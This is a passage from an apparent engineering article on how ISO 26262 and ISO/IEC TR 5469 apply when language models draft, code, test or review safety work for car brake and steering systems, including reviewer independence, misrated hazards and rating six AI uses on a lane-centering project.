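Part 2 lets assessors choose the breadth and depth of their work, decide which information they need and call on the people responsible for a document. But it does not require authors to mark AI-generated content, so an assessor who wants to know which content is AI-generated has to ask.

42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electronic parking brakes, explains confirmation measures to engineers and shows why disclosure is useful. ISO requires the company to finish the assessment before release, but the article's English version requires it only to finish "the planning process". A team that followed this version could release a car with a complete plan and an unfinished assessment. The sentence is grammatical and sits under the correct clause number, but the page discloses at the end that ChatGPT translated it from Chinese.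 The mistake may already be in the original, but the notice gives readers a good reason to check the wording against the standard.

The following questions are an interpretation of what an assessor would need, since the standard doesn't list them:

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which parts did a model write, and which documents did it have? | If it never received the safety goals, it couldn't check a requirement against them |
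| Who reviewed the output, and what did they compare it with? | A signature doesn't show that anyone looked for missing content |
| How many planted errors did the reviewers find? | This is the most direct evidence for the catch rate that the safety argument assumes |
| Did the reviewers use the same model as the author? | They may have missed the same errors |
| Has a model changed the document since the review? | The reviewer approved a different version |

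The standard requires each report on a confirmation measure to name the revision that the reviewer examined. If the system changes afterwards, the company has to repeat or supplement the relevant measures. If an AI agent tidies up an approved safety concept, the company may be left with a valid report on a document it no longer uses. Locking the approved revision is the safest way to prevent this.

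Assessors should also check how the project closed its safety anomalies, which are conditions that could lead to harm. ISO accepts an anomaly as closed only if the team has put an adequate safety measure in place and verified that it works, or if someone has judged the remaining risk reasonable and recorded why. Someone then has to review the recorded reasons. If an agent closes an engineer's question about the 500 milliseconds as a duplicate and gives no reasons, the anomaly is still open under the standard, even if the tracking software shows it as closed. Because a language model can easily write plausible reasons, the assessor should also trace some of them back to the test or calculation they rely on.

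### Whether AI may help with a confirmation measure

ISO wrote the rules for human reviewers. The table separates the wording from what it probably means for AI:

| Use of AI | What the standard requires or allows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| As the reviewer | The company appoints a competent person, who reports a judgement | Not allowed |
| As an assistant to the reviewer | Assistants are persons with an independence of at least I1, and the reviewer must appraise their input | An AI tool can't hold this role, but the reviewer should appraise its output in the same way |
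| As a tool that the reviewer uses | Reviewers must have access to the relevant information and tools | Allowed, if the reviewer can defend the judgement without pointing to the tool |
| To approve the release | The release document contains the name and signature of the person responsible | Not allowed |

ISO has marked Part 2 for revision, so a later edition could address AI explicitly. Until then, the assessor remains responsible for the result even when assistants have done part of the work, and the same presumably applies when the assessor uses a model.

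A model is well suited to some parts of a safety case review, such as checking that the cited documents exist, refer to one another properly and contain no contradictions. For example, it can search thousands of pages and find that a requirement allows 50 milliseconds while the test report uses 500. The reviewer can confirm this in a minute by opening both documents. The reviewer also has to judge whether the argument as a whole is convincing. Using a model for this is much riskier, because the reviewer has no quick way to check the answer.

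The greatest danger is that the reviewer takes silence from the tool as a good sign. By the logic of tool classification, a model that can miss a contradiction is TI2. Hardly any checks follow a final assessment, so if the assessor relies on the model to find contradictions, TD3 and TCL3 are the natural ratings. If the assessor reads the important documents anyway and uses the model only for additional hints, a better rating is possible. (Applying the classification to an assessor's own tools is again an interpretation.)

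### Two departments, one model

If an engineer writes the technical safety concept with the company's AI assistant and a reviewer from another department checks it with the same assistant, the review formally satisfies I3. ISO states that "independence" in the standard means organisational independence, and the two people have separate managers, budgets and release authority.

ISO's aims for organisational independence are to prevent conflicts of interest and to provide an objective and unbiased viewpoint. Sharing an assistant doesn't affect the first aim, which is one argument for accepting it. A reviewer who doesn't answer for the project's deadline can still reject a document that the author's manager wants approved. But sharing harms the second aim, because the assistant may give both people the same wrong explanation of why 500 milliseconds is acceptable.

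The problem can get worse when a careful author runs the assistant on a draft and corrects what it finds before sending the draft to the reviewer. For example, if a draft contains 100 defects and the author corrects the 70 that the assistant finds, the 30 it missed remain. If the reviewer then runs the same assistant, it may find only a handful of them, even though its measured catch rate is 70%. The reviewer sees a nearly clean report and concludes that the document is good.

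Part 9 of ISO 26262 gives use of the same software tool as an example of something that can cause two supposedly independent parts of a vehicle to fail together. The definition of an independent reviewer in Part 2 does not mention shared tools. A company could apply the same idea to reviews and record which AI tools the author and the reviewer used, as it would record a shared component in a design.

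The independence levels should then apply to the reading that people do without the tool. A reviewer at I3 would record findings before opening the assistant, using the original safety goals as well as the documents the author selected. Switching to a different model would help less, because models from different vendors also share many errors.

### A hazard that the model rates too low

If a model drafts a HARA and rates loss of braking QM instead of ASIL D, the mistake affects every later step. The table shows how it weakens the checks, assuming that the system has no other hazard with a higher rating:

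| Later check | Correct rating: D | Wrong rating: B | Wrong rating: QM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the HARA | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the technical safety concept | I3 | I1 | Not required |
| Simulation of the system design | Highly recommended | Recommended | Not required |
| Review of the safety validation specification | I2 | I1 | Not required |
| Functional safety assessment | I3 | I0 | Not required |

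As the first row shows, the HARA review needs I3 at every rating, so a wrong rating can't weaken the review that is supposed to find it. The reviewer has to judge the QM ratings as well as the ASILs, including the S0, E0 and C0 classes that leave a hazard without an ASIL. For AI-made HARAs, the I3 requirement may be the most valuable rule in Part 2.

The review is still only one check. At the average error rate that Wu and colleagues measured for direct answers, a model would wrongly rate about 6 out of 40 ASIL A to C hazards as QM. If the reviewer catches 60% of these mistakes, two or three hazards go through the rest of the project without safety requirements.

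Later steps correct some wrong ratings. ISO requires companies to validate the assumptions behind the ASIL, including how drivers react. If the model's rating was based on the assumption that most drivers could cope with a certain loss of brake pressure, test drives may show that they can't. ISO notes that the design influences controllability, whereas exposure and severity depend on the scenario. A test drive is therefore less likely to expose a mistake about how often people drive in heavy traffic. A hazard rated QM may not get a test drive at all, because it has no safety goal to validate.

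A missing hazard is harder to catch than a misrated one. The prescribed HARA review mostly checks whether the events the team identified are defined and rated correctly, and whether the safety goals cover them. A general note also advises reviewers to check completeness, but notes in the standard are only guidance. A reviewer who answers only the listed questions could approve a list that is rated correctly but lacks a hazard.

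The damage from a wrong rating also depends on the system's other hazards, because the independence levels usually follow the highest ASIL in the whole system. If a brake system has another hazard correctly rated ASIL D, its reviewers still have to meet I3, and an assessor from another department may notice the mistake later. In that case, the team uses weaker methods only for the requirements of the misrated hazard. The damage is greatest in a system with a single serious hazard, because one wrong rating removes almost every independent check.

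Reviewers are more likely to find wrong ratings if they start with the QM ratings, although the ASIL D entries look more important. ISO's guidance also suggests comparing similar hazardous events across the company's products. If three earlier projects rated loss of braking ASIL D and the new one rates it lower, someone has to explain why. A model can collect the earlier ratings, and the reviewer can check each against the original HARA.

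### One tool for both channels

ASIL decomposition lets engineers replace one requirement with redundant requirements at lower ASILs, assigned to independent parts of the system. Omnex explains that a part rated "ASIL B(D)" needs only ASIL B development, although the safety goal is still ASIL D. The company developing the system needs evidence that the parts are sufficiently independent.

In the brake system, one channel could reject wheel-speed readings older than 50 milliseconds. A second channel, on a separate processor, could monitor brake pressure and switch off the antilock function if that function keeps the pressure low for too long. Either channel alone would prevent a dangerous loss of braking, so engineers might develop each to ASIL B(D).

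Now suppose that one AI tool designs and codes both channels, and that it dangerously misreads 2% of the requirements for each. If its mistakes in the two channels were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or 1 in 2,500. If half of the mistakes in the first channel also occur in the second, both are wrong in 1% of cases, or 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the risk. The company accepted weaker methods for both channels because it expected independent mistakes, and both channels may be wrong 25 times as often as it expected.

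Some of the standard's rules can expose this problem. Reviewers of the functional and technical safety concepts should evaluate whether a decomposition is valid, including whether the requirements are really redundant and the required independence is feasible. The project also has to analyse dependent failures, and Part 9 mentions shared software tools in that context. On a reasonable reading, an analysis that omits the shared AI tool is incomplete, although ISO probably had conventional tools in mind.

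According to Omnex, confirmation measures must follow the ASIL of the original safety goal, but the 2018 table is more lenient about the technical safety concept. If engineers have already split the requirement in the functional safety concept, the company may consider the lower ASIL. A colleague of the author (I1) could then review a B(D) design that would otherwise need a reviewer from another department (I3). When one AI tool has designed both channels, the company should use the stricter rule, because this review is one of the few opportunities to notice a mistake that both channels share.

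A language model that designs both channels has to interpret the requirement, and it may misinterpret it in the same way for each. Engineers have always used the same compiler for both channels, and a compiler can also damage both, which is one reason companies qualify compilers or check their output. But a compiler translates finished code and has no part in deciding what the requirement means.

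The objection is stronger if the model does less. If two engineers design the channels separately, each writes tests from the requirement, and the model writes only the code, a shared misunderstanding has to get past two sets of tests that don't come from the model. If the model does the design work too, the company can have a person design one of the channels or develop one channel to full ASIL D without relying on the other. None of these measures helps if the original safety goal is wrong, since both channels follow it.

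### QM and ASIL D in the same file

A source file in the brake control unit might contain a QM routine that records brake-pad wear for the workshop, alongside the ASIL D routine that checks wheel-speed readings. According to ISO, Part 9 includes criteria for such elements to coexist. In essence, engineers must develop everything to the highest ASIL present unless they can show that the lower-rated part can't interfere with the higher-rated one, for instance by overwriting its memory.

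An engineer now asks a coding agent to simplify the wear routine. The wear routine and the ASIL D routine share a timer that counts milliseconds. The agent changes the timer to count in steps of 10 milliseconds, which is precise enough for brake pads. The ASIL D routine still compares the age of each reading with 50, but 50 steps now last 500 milliseconds. The task was QM, and the agent didn't edit the ASIL D routine.

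As with the Jeep update, the criticality of this use depends on the highest ASIL of anything the tool can change or affect. This is an interpretation based on the reasoning behind the coexistence criteria. The team has to rerun the ASIL D tests after every change to the file. It can avoid much of this work by moving the wear routine into a separate part of the software with its own timer and protected memory, and giving the agent access only to that part.

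Requirements documents raise a similar problem, although the coexistence criteria apply to parts of the vehicle, not to documents. Suppose a model moves a specification's 300 QM and 20 ASIL D requirements into a new template. If it alters the meaning of 1% of them, about three will be wrong, and there is an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that at least one is rated ASIL D.

The team doesn't need to read all 320 with the same care. A conventional program can list every ASIL D requirement whose wording has changed, and an engineer can compare each with the approved version. Shared definitions need the same check. If the model changes the glossary so that a reading's age is measured from when the control unit receives it, the meaning of the 50-millisecond requirement changes without any change to its wording.

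## The verification and validation problems in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (often cited as ISO/TR 5469), explains why AI is hard to verify, which ISO 26262 does not. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the report in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. The third category includes using a language model to draft brake requirements, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover.

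TR 5469 builds on IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a company can't violate it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts use IEC documents, binding or not, as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done. After an accident, a car maker might therefore have to explain why it ignored the problems TR 5469 describes.

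The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 mentions AI used to "design and develop" safety functions. The planned successor, TS 22440, adds "verify", according to the British standards body BSI. An AI tool that judges test results is therefore harder to place under TR 5469 than one that writes code.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by how people use it and by how well existing safety standards fit it. The car examples in this table are illustrative:

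| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to brake for a pedestrian |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A neural network diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1 | Only in development, and automated decision-making is possible | See below |
| B2 | Only in development, and automated decision-making is not possible | See below |
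| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A cruise control follows so closely that the emergency brake has to step in more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A voice assistant runs on an isolated processor |

AI belongs to technology Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, to Class II if those standards are not enough but additional methods can fill the gap, and to Class III if no known methods can. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

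For Class I, companies can apply the existing standards. Under the classification table, Class II at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the company has to work out. For Class III at these levels, the table lists no way to reduce the risk enough. At level D, the existing standards suffice for any class.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, criticises both scales in a draft of TR 5469. The usage levels ignore the risk from the whole system, so a brake and a seat heater can get the same level. The technology classes depend only on whether safety standards fit the AI, although the lack of suitable standards was the reason for writing TR 5469. The draft treated AI in development as less critical than AI in a safety function, but the published table has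 the same entry for both in Class II, so it doesn't help a company rank its uses of AI.

A language model that a car supplier rents could well be Class III, because the supplier can't examine how the vendor built it. Read literally, the table then leaves no acceptable way to use the model in development, even for code that engineers test thoroughly. This odd result comes from classifying the model without considering what engineers can do with its output.

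### What "automated decision-making" refers to

The phrase that separates B1 from B2 could refer to decisions made by the finished vehicle function or by the AI tool. If it refers to the vehicle function, any use of AI to develop an antilock function would be B1, because that function releases brake pressure by itself. If it refers to the tool, an agent that adds its own code to the project would be B1, and an assistant whose suggestions an engineer has to approve would be B2.

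| Use of AI | Level if the phrase refers to the function | Level if it refers to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes antilock code and adds it to the project unsupervised | B1 | B1 |
| A model suggests antilock code and an engineer approves every change | B1 | B2 |
| An agent writes code for a brake-wear lamp and adds it unsupervised | B2 | B1 |
| A model suggests code for the lamp and an engineer approves every change | B2 | B2 |

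The wording of TR 5469 suggests that levels B1 and B2 concern the function developed using AI. The definition of B1 refers to decision-making "of the function developed using AI technology", and the definition of B2 also mentions the function. The parallel levels A1 and A2 clearly concern what the finished system does.

Engineers may still expect the other meaning because they are used to asking what a tool can do without permission. Di Miscio and Saracino, for example, give their requirements reviewer a separate AI usage rating of AI-TU1, meaning a lower AI-related risk. Their reason is that the AI can't change requirements on its own.

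Two companies that interpret the phrase differently could give opposite ratings to the same pair of uses. This difference has little practical effect for now, since the table has the same entries for B1 and B2. A company judging criticality can record both what the function does without the driver and what the tool does without an engineer, since it needs both anyway.

### No specification in advance

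Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying and validating AI. The clause applies to Class II AI at levels A1 to C, which formally includes development tools. But it concentrates on models that a developer trains for a particular job, such as detecting pedestrians, whereas car companies usually rent a language model that someone else trained for general use. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation" for a step in training. A vendor's validation results therefore have nothing to do with safety validation.)

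A trained model has no specification written beforehand. Training images take the place of requirements, so engineers can't trace a particular behaviour back to a written requirement. A goal such as detecting every pedestrian on the road is also hard to turn into a list of cases. If nobody thinks to include people in wheelchairs, the network may not recognise them.

When a language model is used as a tool, the task determines whether there is a specification to check its output against. The brake routine has one, with a figure of 50 milliseconds, but a HARA has no agreed definition of a correct hazard list. Siddique gives three reasons. First, the same failure can deserve different severity ratings in different settings. Second, nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every dangerous failure. Third, experts legitimately disagree, so five experienced engineers would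 draw five different fault trees for the same system.

All of this is equally true of analyses that people write without AI. Companies have accepted this and relied on the analysts' training and experience. A language model has no comparable record, so the company needs to measure how many hazards the model misses, which would require a complete list of hazards. Wu and colleagues gave the models each driving situation and the malfunction, so their test could measure wrong ratings but not how many hazards a model would miss if it had to identify them itself.

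### Behaviour that cannot be separated

In conventional safety software, engineers match each risk with one or more safeguards, which they usually design not to interfere with one another so that they can test each one separately. A neural network has no such separate parts. If engineers add night-time training images to help it detect pedestrians in the dark, the new training may also change how well it detects cyclists in daylight.

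The same thing can happen when a team changes the instructions for a language model. Suppose a tool that reviews requirements overlooks missing units, so the team adds a sentence telling it to look for them. The tool now finds the missing units but may report fewer contradictory time limits. Nobody can predict this by reading the new sentence, so the team has to repeat all its tests after every change.

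The problem does not affect the finished document, where an engineer can correct one requirement by hand without changing the others. If the engineer asks the model to make the correction, it may alter other requirements as well.

### Limited test coverage

Engineers design some tests from the description of the problem and others from the structure of the software. In conventional software, the two kinds of test are related. For example, a requirement to ignore old wheel-speed readings leads to a branch in the code, so testing that branch also gives some evidence of whether the software meets the requirement.

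This relationship is mostly missing in a neural network. The network does much the same calculations for every image, so testing it on one photograph can run nearly all of its code without showing which pedestrians it would miss.

Language models have the same weakness, and they accept almost any text as input. A requirement with three equivalent wordings at each of ten places can be written in 59,049 (3¹⁰) ways with the same meaning. The model might process some of these versions incorrectly, and a test set can contain only a few of them.

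When a model writes a brake routine, though, the result is ordinary code, so engineers can measure how much of it their tests exercise even if they know nothing about the model's internals.

### Unpredictable output

TR 5469 points out that an AI algorithm may be deterministic, even though people often describe its output as probabilistic. A pedestrian detector, for example, can always give the same result for the same image but a different result when a shadow moves slightly. Language models are usually even less predictable. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that this is awkward for safety engineers, whose arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically.

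Di Miscio and Saracino respond by surrounding the model with predictable software that gives it consistent, versioned input. They write that "the model may be non-deterministic; the governance had better not be." Such software can ensure that the model receives the current safety goals every time, but not that it interprets them correctly.

Unpredictability matters less for a drafting tool than for a component in the car. A pedestrian detector makes new decisions whenever the car is moving, and any of them could be wrong. A drafting tool produces a document that engineers check and approve, and the text stays the same after that. If the approved requirement allows 50 milliseconds, it doesn't matter that the model might have written 500 in another run.

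A reviewing tool doesn't have this advantage. It may find a defect one day and miss it the next, so the outcome depends on when the team runs it.

### Drift

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift, both of which happen when conditions change but the model doesn't. In data drift, the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, perhaps because the season changes or a replacement sensor has different electrical characteristics. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For instance, a distance between a worker and a machine may be safe until the company runs the machine faster.

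A rented language model can change even when the conditions it is used in stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model without announcing it, the team does not know that its evidence about error rates is out of date. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which deals with software that controls physical machines, describes a conflict even for announced updates, because language models advance rapidly but requalifying every version is slow and expensive.

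A team can check for silent updates by regularly running the tool on a fixed set of known defects, but a small set may not reveal them. Suppose the tool normally misses 10% of defects and an update raises this to 20%. With 50 defects and an alarm at 10 misses, the team has a 56% chance of noticing. With 200 defects and an alarm at 29 misses, the chance is about 98%. In both cases, an unchanged tool would set off a false alarm in 2% to 3% of runs.

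The usual kinds of drift also affect tools. A company may test a reviewing tool on hydraulic brakes and later use it on electric ones. Or it may reduce the maximum permitted age of a wheel-speed reading from 50 to 40 milliseconds, while the tool still accepts 50 because nobody updated its reference documents.

The classification table also assumes that AI at levels A1 to C learns only offline, during development. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a tool that stores earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, even if nobody retrains the underlying model.

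### Verifying the tool or verifying its output

The main objection to applying clause 9 to tools is that a company doesn't need to verify the model if it can verify what the model produced. TR 5469 offers some support for this, mentioning that a person can sometimes extract knowledge from an AI model and put it into traditional software, which engineers can verify without the model. A language model that writes a brake routine produces traditional software directly.

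The objection is largely right for code. The finished routine has a specification, its branches can be tested separately, and it doesn't change when the vendor updates the model. Engineers still need good, independent tests. The objection applies even better to formal proofs, because checking a proof doesn't involve the model.

The objection fails when engineers must judge whether an analysis is complete, because they can find missing hazards only by redoing much of it. A company that skips this work is still relying on the model.

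AI verdicts on tests are another exception. A test oracle is the source that determines whether a test has passed or failed. When a language model is the oracle, its output may be only the word "pass", which gives a reviewer nothing to examine. Suppose 10,000 test runs include 100 failures, and the model reports 95 of them and passes the other 5. An engineer who rereads 200 of the 9,905 passed runs has about a 10% chance of finding even one of the missed failures. Unless people reread nearly everything, the company has to know how often the model is wrong, and all five verification and validation problems apply again.

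Ladkin calls a subject precise if questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague if they don't. He developed this distinction for AI inside machines and excluded language models, but it is useful here too. Whether the antilock function switched off within 50 milliseconds is a precise question, and a conventional program can answer it from the test log. A company is more likely to want a language model for vague questions, such as whether a test driver's notes describe worrying brake behaviour, but the model's verdicts on those are the hardest to check.

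Ladkin also calls a model traceable if it can supply the reasoning that justifies an answer. A tool that quotes the worrying sentence from the driver's notes lets an engineer check the alarm in seconds. If the tool finds nothing worrying, it has no sentence to quote, and the engineer would have to read all the notes to check that result.

Agents weaken the objection further, because they may act before anyone has an output to verify. Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for describing AI as a source of knowledge that other software consults, which doesn't fit an adaptive controller that sends commands to an aircraft's control surfaces. It also doesn't fit an agent that edits files and runs programs. Engineers can review the agent's code without learning that the agent also changed a setting on the test bench.

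### Remedies that work for tools

Many of the remedies in TR 5469 involve changing the model, for example by training it on deliberately distorted images or removing unneeded parts of the network. A car supplier can do this with its own pedestrian detector but not with a rented language model. A model's explanations of its decisions are also of limited use, because they can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete.

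Remedies that work from outside the model transfer better. The examples below are illustrative:

| Remedy | For a pedestrian detector | For a language-model tool |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that cover the identified risks | Images for each hazard, with different weather and clothing | Planted defects of each dangerous kind, including missing requirements |
| Tests for stability | Slightly altered images | Reworded requirements |
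| Supervision | A conventional program restricts what the car may do | A conventional program rejects time limits above 250 milliseconds |
| Back-up | A simpler controller takes over | The last approved version stays in force and an engineer does the work |
| Redundancy | Networks with different training data | A separate analysis by engineers |
| Monitoring | Incidents on the road lead to new tests | Errors that people find later lead to new tests |

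Test data have to be independent of the training data. A team can't see what a vendor used for training, so it should write its own test cases and keep them off the internet. Otherwise the model may have been trained on the answers.

A team can run stability tests without a complete set of right answers. The tool's verdict should stay the same when an engineer rewords a sound requirement without changing its meaning, and it should change when the engineer replaces 50 milliseconds with 500. A tool can pass such tests and still miss a kind of defect that nobody thought to test for.

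Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, present supervision, back-up and redundancy as the three basic ways to build a safe system around AI. Supervision by fixed limits has an inherent trade-off. If the limits are too tight, the AI adds nothing to what the limiter already does. The program in the table would reject 500 milliseconds but accept a wrong limit of 200. A program containing the right limit for every requirement would catch both errors, but it would also make the model unnecessary for supplying the number.

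A fallback for AI is easier to provide in an office than in a car. If the AI fails in a car travelling at 100 km/h, someone or something still has to control the car. A program can discard unacceptable output from a drafting tool, and the company loses only time.

Redundancy is the most useful remedy for incomplete analyses, provided the second analysis differs enough from the first. TR 5469 recommends different teams, training data and problem formulations, and warns against relying on comparisons between AI systems built from the same data. Engineers who haven't seen the model's answer are therefore a better choice for the second analysis than another language model.

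In an invented example, a system has 100 hazardous events. The model finds 60, and engineers working alone find 70. If their misses are independent, the two lists together contain 88. If the engineers instead start from the model's list, Siddique estimates, without having measured this, that they would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the model found. If they then find only 40% of the 40 events it missed, the final list contains 76. The same people with the same tool would miss 24 events instead of 12. For this reason, Siddique wants companies to qualify the whole workflow and not just the tool.

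Teams need to control changes to the AI tool as strictly as changes to the vehicle's software. IET recommends extending configuration control to AI tools, and TR 5469 suggests planning what to do when a model changes. For a rented language model, the team can record the model version, instructions and reference documents used for each output, and decide beforehand which tests to repeat when any of them changes. The team also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates, because regular testing on known defects will sometimes fail to detect an update.

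## Rating six uses of AI on one steering project

A lane-centering system steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) took a generic system of this kind through the concept phase of ISO 26262 in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a companion to the brake study. One of the five hazards they found is that the system steers too far and the car leaves its lane. At 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided main road, this can end in a head-on collision. They rated that case S3, E4 and C3, and the hazard is ASIL D at every level of automation.

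The hazard, its ASIL, the main requirements and the bench test used here come from that analysis. The requirements limit the torque the system may apply to the steering. If the calculated torque exceeds the limit, the system must enter a safe state and warn the driver.

The rest of the project is invented. The torque limit is 3 newton metres in either direction, and the system has to switch off within 100 milliseconds of a request for more torque. The driver has to keep watching the road, so switching off at once is an acceptable safe state. The software stores torque to the right as a positive number and torque to the left as a negative one. The project uses a language model for six jobs.

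### The rule and the ratings

All six jobs affect ASIL D work, and a mistake is plausible in each. The ratings therefore depend on which later checks can reveal the mistake:

- **High:** at most one later check can reveal it.
- **Medium:** two or more can, but they all test only samples or rely on a person to notice.
- **Low:** two or more can, and one of them is a conventional program that compares every case with a criterion written by engineers.

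The rating is low for QM work, provided the tool can't affect anything rated above QM. This rule is only one reasonable choice, and a company would have to extend it to ASIL A, B and C. Each rating assumes people do the other five jobs.

| Use of AI | Likely error | Later checks that can reveal it | ASIL | TI and TD | Rating | Cheapest measure, and the rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
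| Draft the hazard list and ratings | Rates the hazard B instead of D | HARA review | D | TI2, TD3 | High | Engineers list and rate the hazards before they see the draft: medium |
| Derive technical safety requirements | Allows 400 milliseconds instead of 100 | Requirements review, safety validation | D | TI2, TD2 | Medium | Engineers set the numbers and a script compares the text with their list: low |
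| Write the torque limiter in C | Limits torque to the right but not to the left | Code review, unit tests, bench tests, safety validation | D | TI2, TD1 | Medium | A program tests every possible torque value: low |
| Generate unit tests for the limiter | Never tests torque to the left | Review of the tests, bench tests, safety validation | D | TI2, TD2 | Medium | A script rejects any set of tests that lacks the required values: low |
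| Judge bench-test results and draft the report | Reports a failed run as passed | Safety validation, if it repeats the same fault | D | TI2, TD3 | High | A script rechecks the raw data: low |
| Draft the safety case | Cites tests to the right as evidence for both directions | Final assessment | D | TI2, TD3 | High | Engineers list the evidence each claim needs before they see the draft: medium |

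The TD ratings are provisional because nobody has yet measured how many of the model's errors the project's checks catch. They also don't determine criticality, since the limiter code is rated TD1 but its criticality is still medium.

### Hazards and requirements

The model could rate the hazard too low through plausible but circular reasoning. The project documents mention a torque limiter, and a driver can easily hold the wheel against 3 newton metres, so the model rates controllability as C1, which together with S3 and E4 gives ASIL B. But the limiter exists because of the hazard, and engineers would then develop it with the weaker methods for ASIL B. Becker and colleagues avoid this error by assuming no limit on the steering torque when they state the safety goal. A test drive probably won't expose the error, since the driver does keep control as long as the limiter works.

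The models tested by Wu and colleagues were weak on controllability. They also often left road curvature, slippery surfaces and poor visibility out of their descriptions, and all three matter when a car steers by itself.

The ratings of the other four lane-centering hazards depend on an assumption about the driver. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) explain in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* that a hazard's ASIL can change with the level of automation. For a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, the four hazards are ASIL B if the design keeps the driver engaged and ASIL D if it doesn't. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 700 milliseconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. If the model copies "the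 driver supervises the system" from a product description without checking whether drivers really do, it can get all four ratings wrong.

Having engineers rate the hazards first takes fairly little work, because they only have to agree on the worst case for each of a handful of hazards. The model can still write up the details, which in the published analysis included 153 malfunctions and 48 driving situations. The engineers' ratings are still needed when the model produces a long draft. In an example from Tetteh and colleagues, one model's eight entries for a car system included warranty claims and a loss of consumer trust, neither of which involves injury.

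When the model derives technical requirements, the most likely trouble is with numbers. Becker and colleagues left several time limits in their requirements "to be determined", so whoever writes the next level of detail has to supply them. Wu and colleagues also asked their nine models how long a fault could last before it caused a hazardous event. On average, the best combination of model and prompt was 314 milliseconds away from the experts' answer, and the worst was 639 milliseconds away. An error of 300 milliseconds would turn the limit of 100 into 400. (Their cases concern unwanted drive force, so the errors for steering could be larger or smaller.)

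Engineers should therefore choose the numbers and let the model write the text. A script can then compare every number in the finished text with the engineers' list. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a rule checker like the one Petrovic and colleagues tested, but in this version a language model also translates the safety guidelines into rules. If the model gets the time limit wrong in the rules too, the checker will accept the wrong number, so engineers should translate the guidelines themselves.

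The bench tests can provide another check with almost no extra work. A test that passes only when the simulated car stays in its lane, as in the published test scenarios, may show that 400 milliseconds is too long. If the test checks only that the system switches off within the time in the requirement, it will pass at 400 milliseconds even if that is too long.

### The limiter and its unit tests

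The limiter has to reject any request above 3 newton metres in either direction. Suppose the model's code only checks whether the request is greater than 3. The code rejects a request for 8 newton metres to the right, but accepts the same request to the left because it is stored as −8, which is less than 3. The code compiles and contains nothing a static analyser would flag.

Code that compiles but behaves wrongly is common, especially in longer programs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on 301 programs for industrial controllers. In the group with the shortest programs, 87% of the results behaved correctly, compared with only 49% in the group with more than 80 lines, where another 24% compiled but behaved wrongly. A ten-line limiter is therefore a better job for a model than a whole steering controller.

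*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) covers two real modules from Scania trucks. One blocks a gearbox when the engine might overspeed, and the other warns the driver when the power-steering fluid is low. The paper reports six attempts by two models, all of which compiled. A proof program confirmed that the three gearbox versions met their specification. It timed out after ten minutes on the three steering-fluid versions, although it had proved the engineers' own version within seconds. Those three versions may still be correct, but the project would have no proof of it.

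Poor written requirements for the steering-fluid module caused part of the difficulty. The researchers could work out what the requirements meant from Scania's existing code, but a model writing a new module may have no existing code to consult.

Coding rule violations affect the rating less because a static analyser finds many of them automatically. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) found that none of five chatbots fully followed the MISRA C++ rules, a common standard for safety-critical code, even when told to. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed a check against the related rules for C in both reported attempts at the Scania gearbox module.

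Amilon and colleagues needed about two person-weeks per module to write the specifications and verify the existing code. The limiter doesn't need that much work because it has a single input. If the software stores torque as a 16-bit whole number, there are only 65,536 possible requests, and a program can try them all in less than a second and compare each result with an engineer's one-line rule. With three such inputs there would be about 280 trillion combinations, and a proof might then be worth two weeks of work.

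Unit tests written by a model could easily miss the limiter's fault, which shows up only with negative numbers. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models generated for complex Java functions. Where a function called for a test with a negative number, the tests included one in only 24% of cases. For simple true-or-false inputs, the figure was above 93%. Coverage wouldn't reveal the fault either, since two tests with 2 and 8 newton metres to the right exercise every branch of the faulty code.

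The risk grows if the model sees the faulty code before it writes the tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which this lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Giving the model only the requirement, as in the experiments of *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), helps because the words "in either direction" at least suggest a test to the left.

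A script is more dependable for a function this small. An engineer lists the values the tests must include, such as 0, 3 and −3, the values just beyond both limits, and a large request in each direction. The script rejects any set of tests that lacks one of them.

### Test results and the safety case

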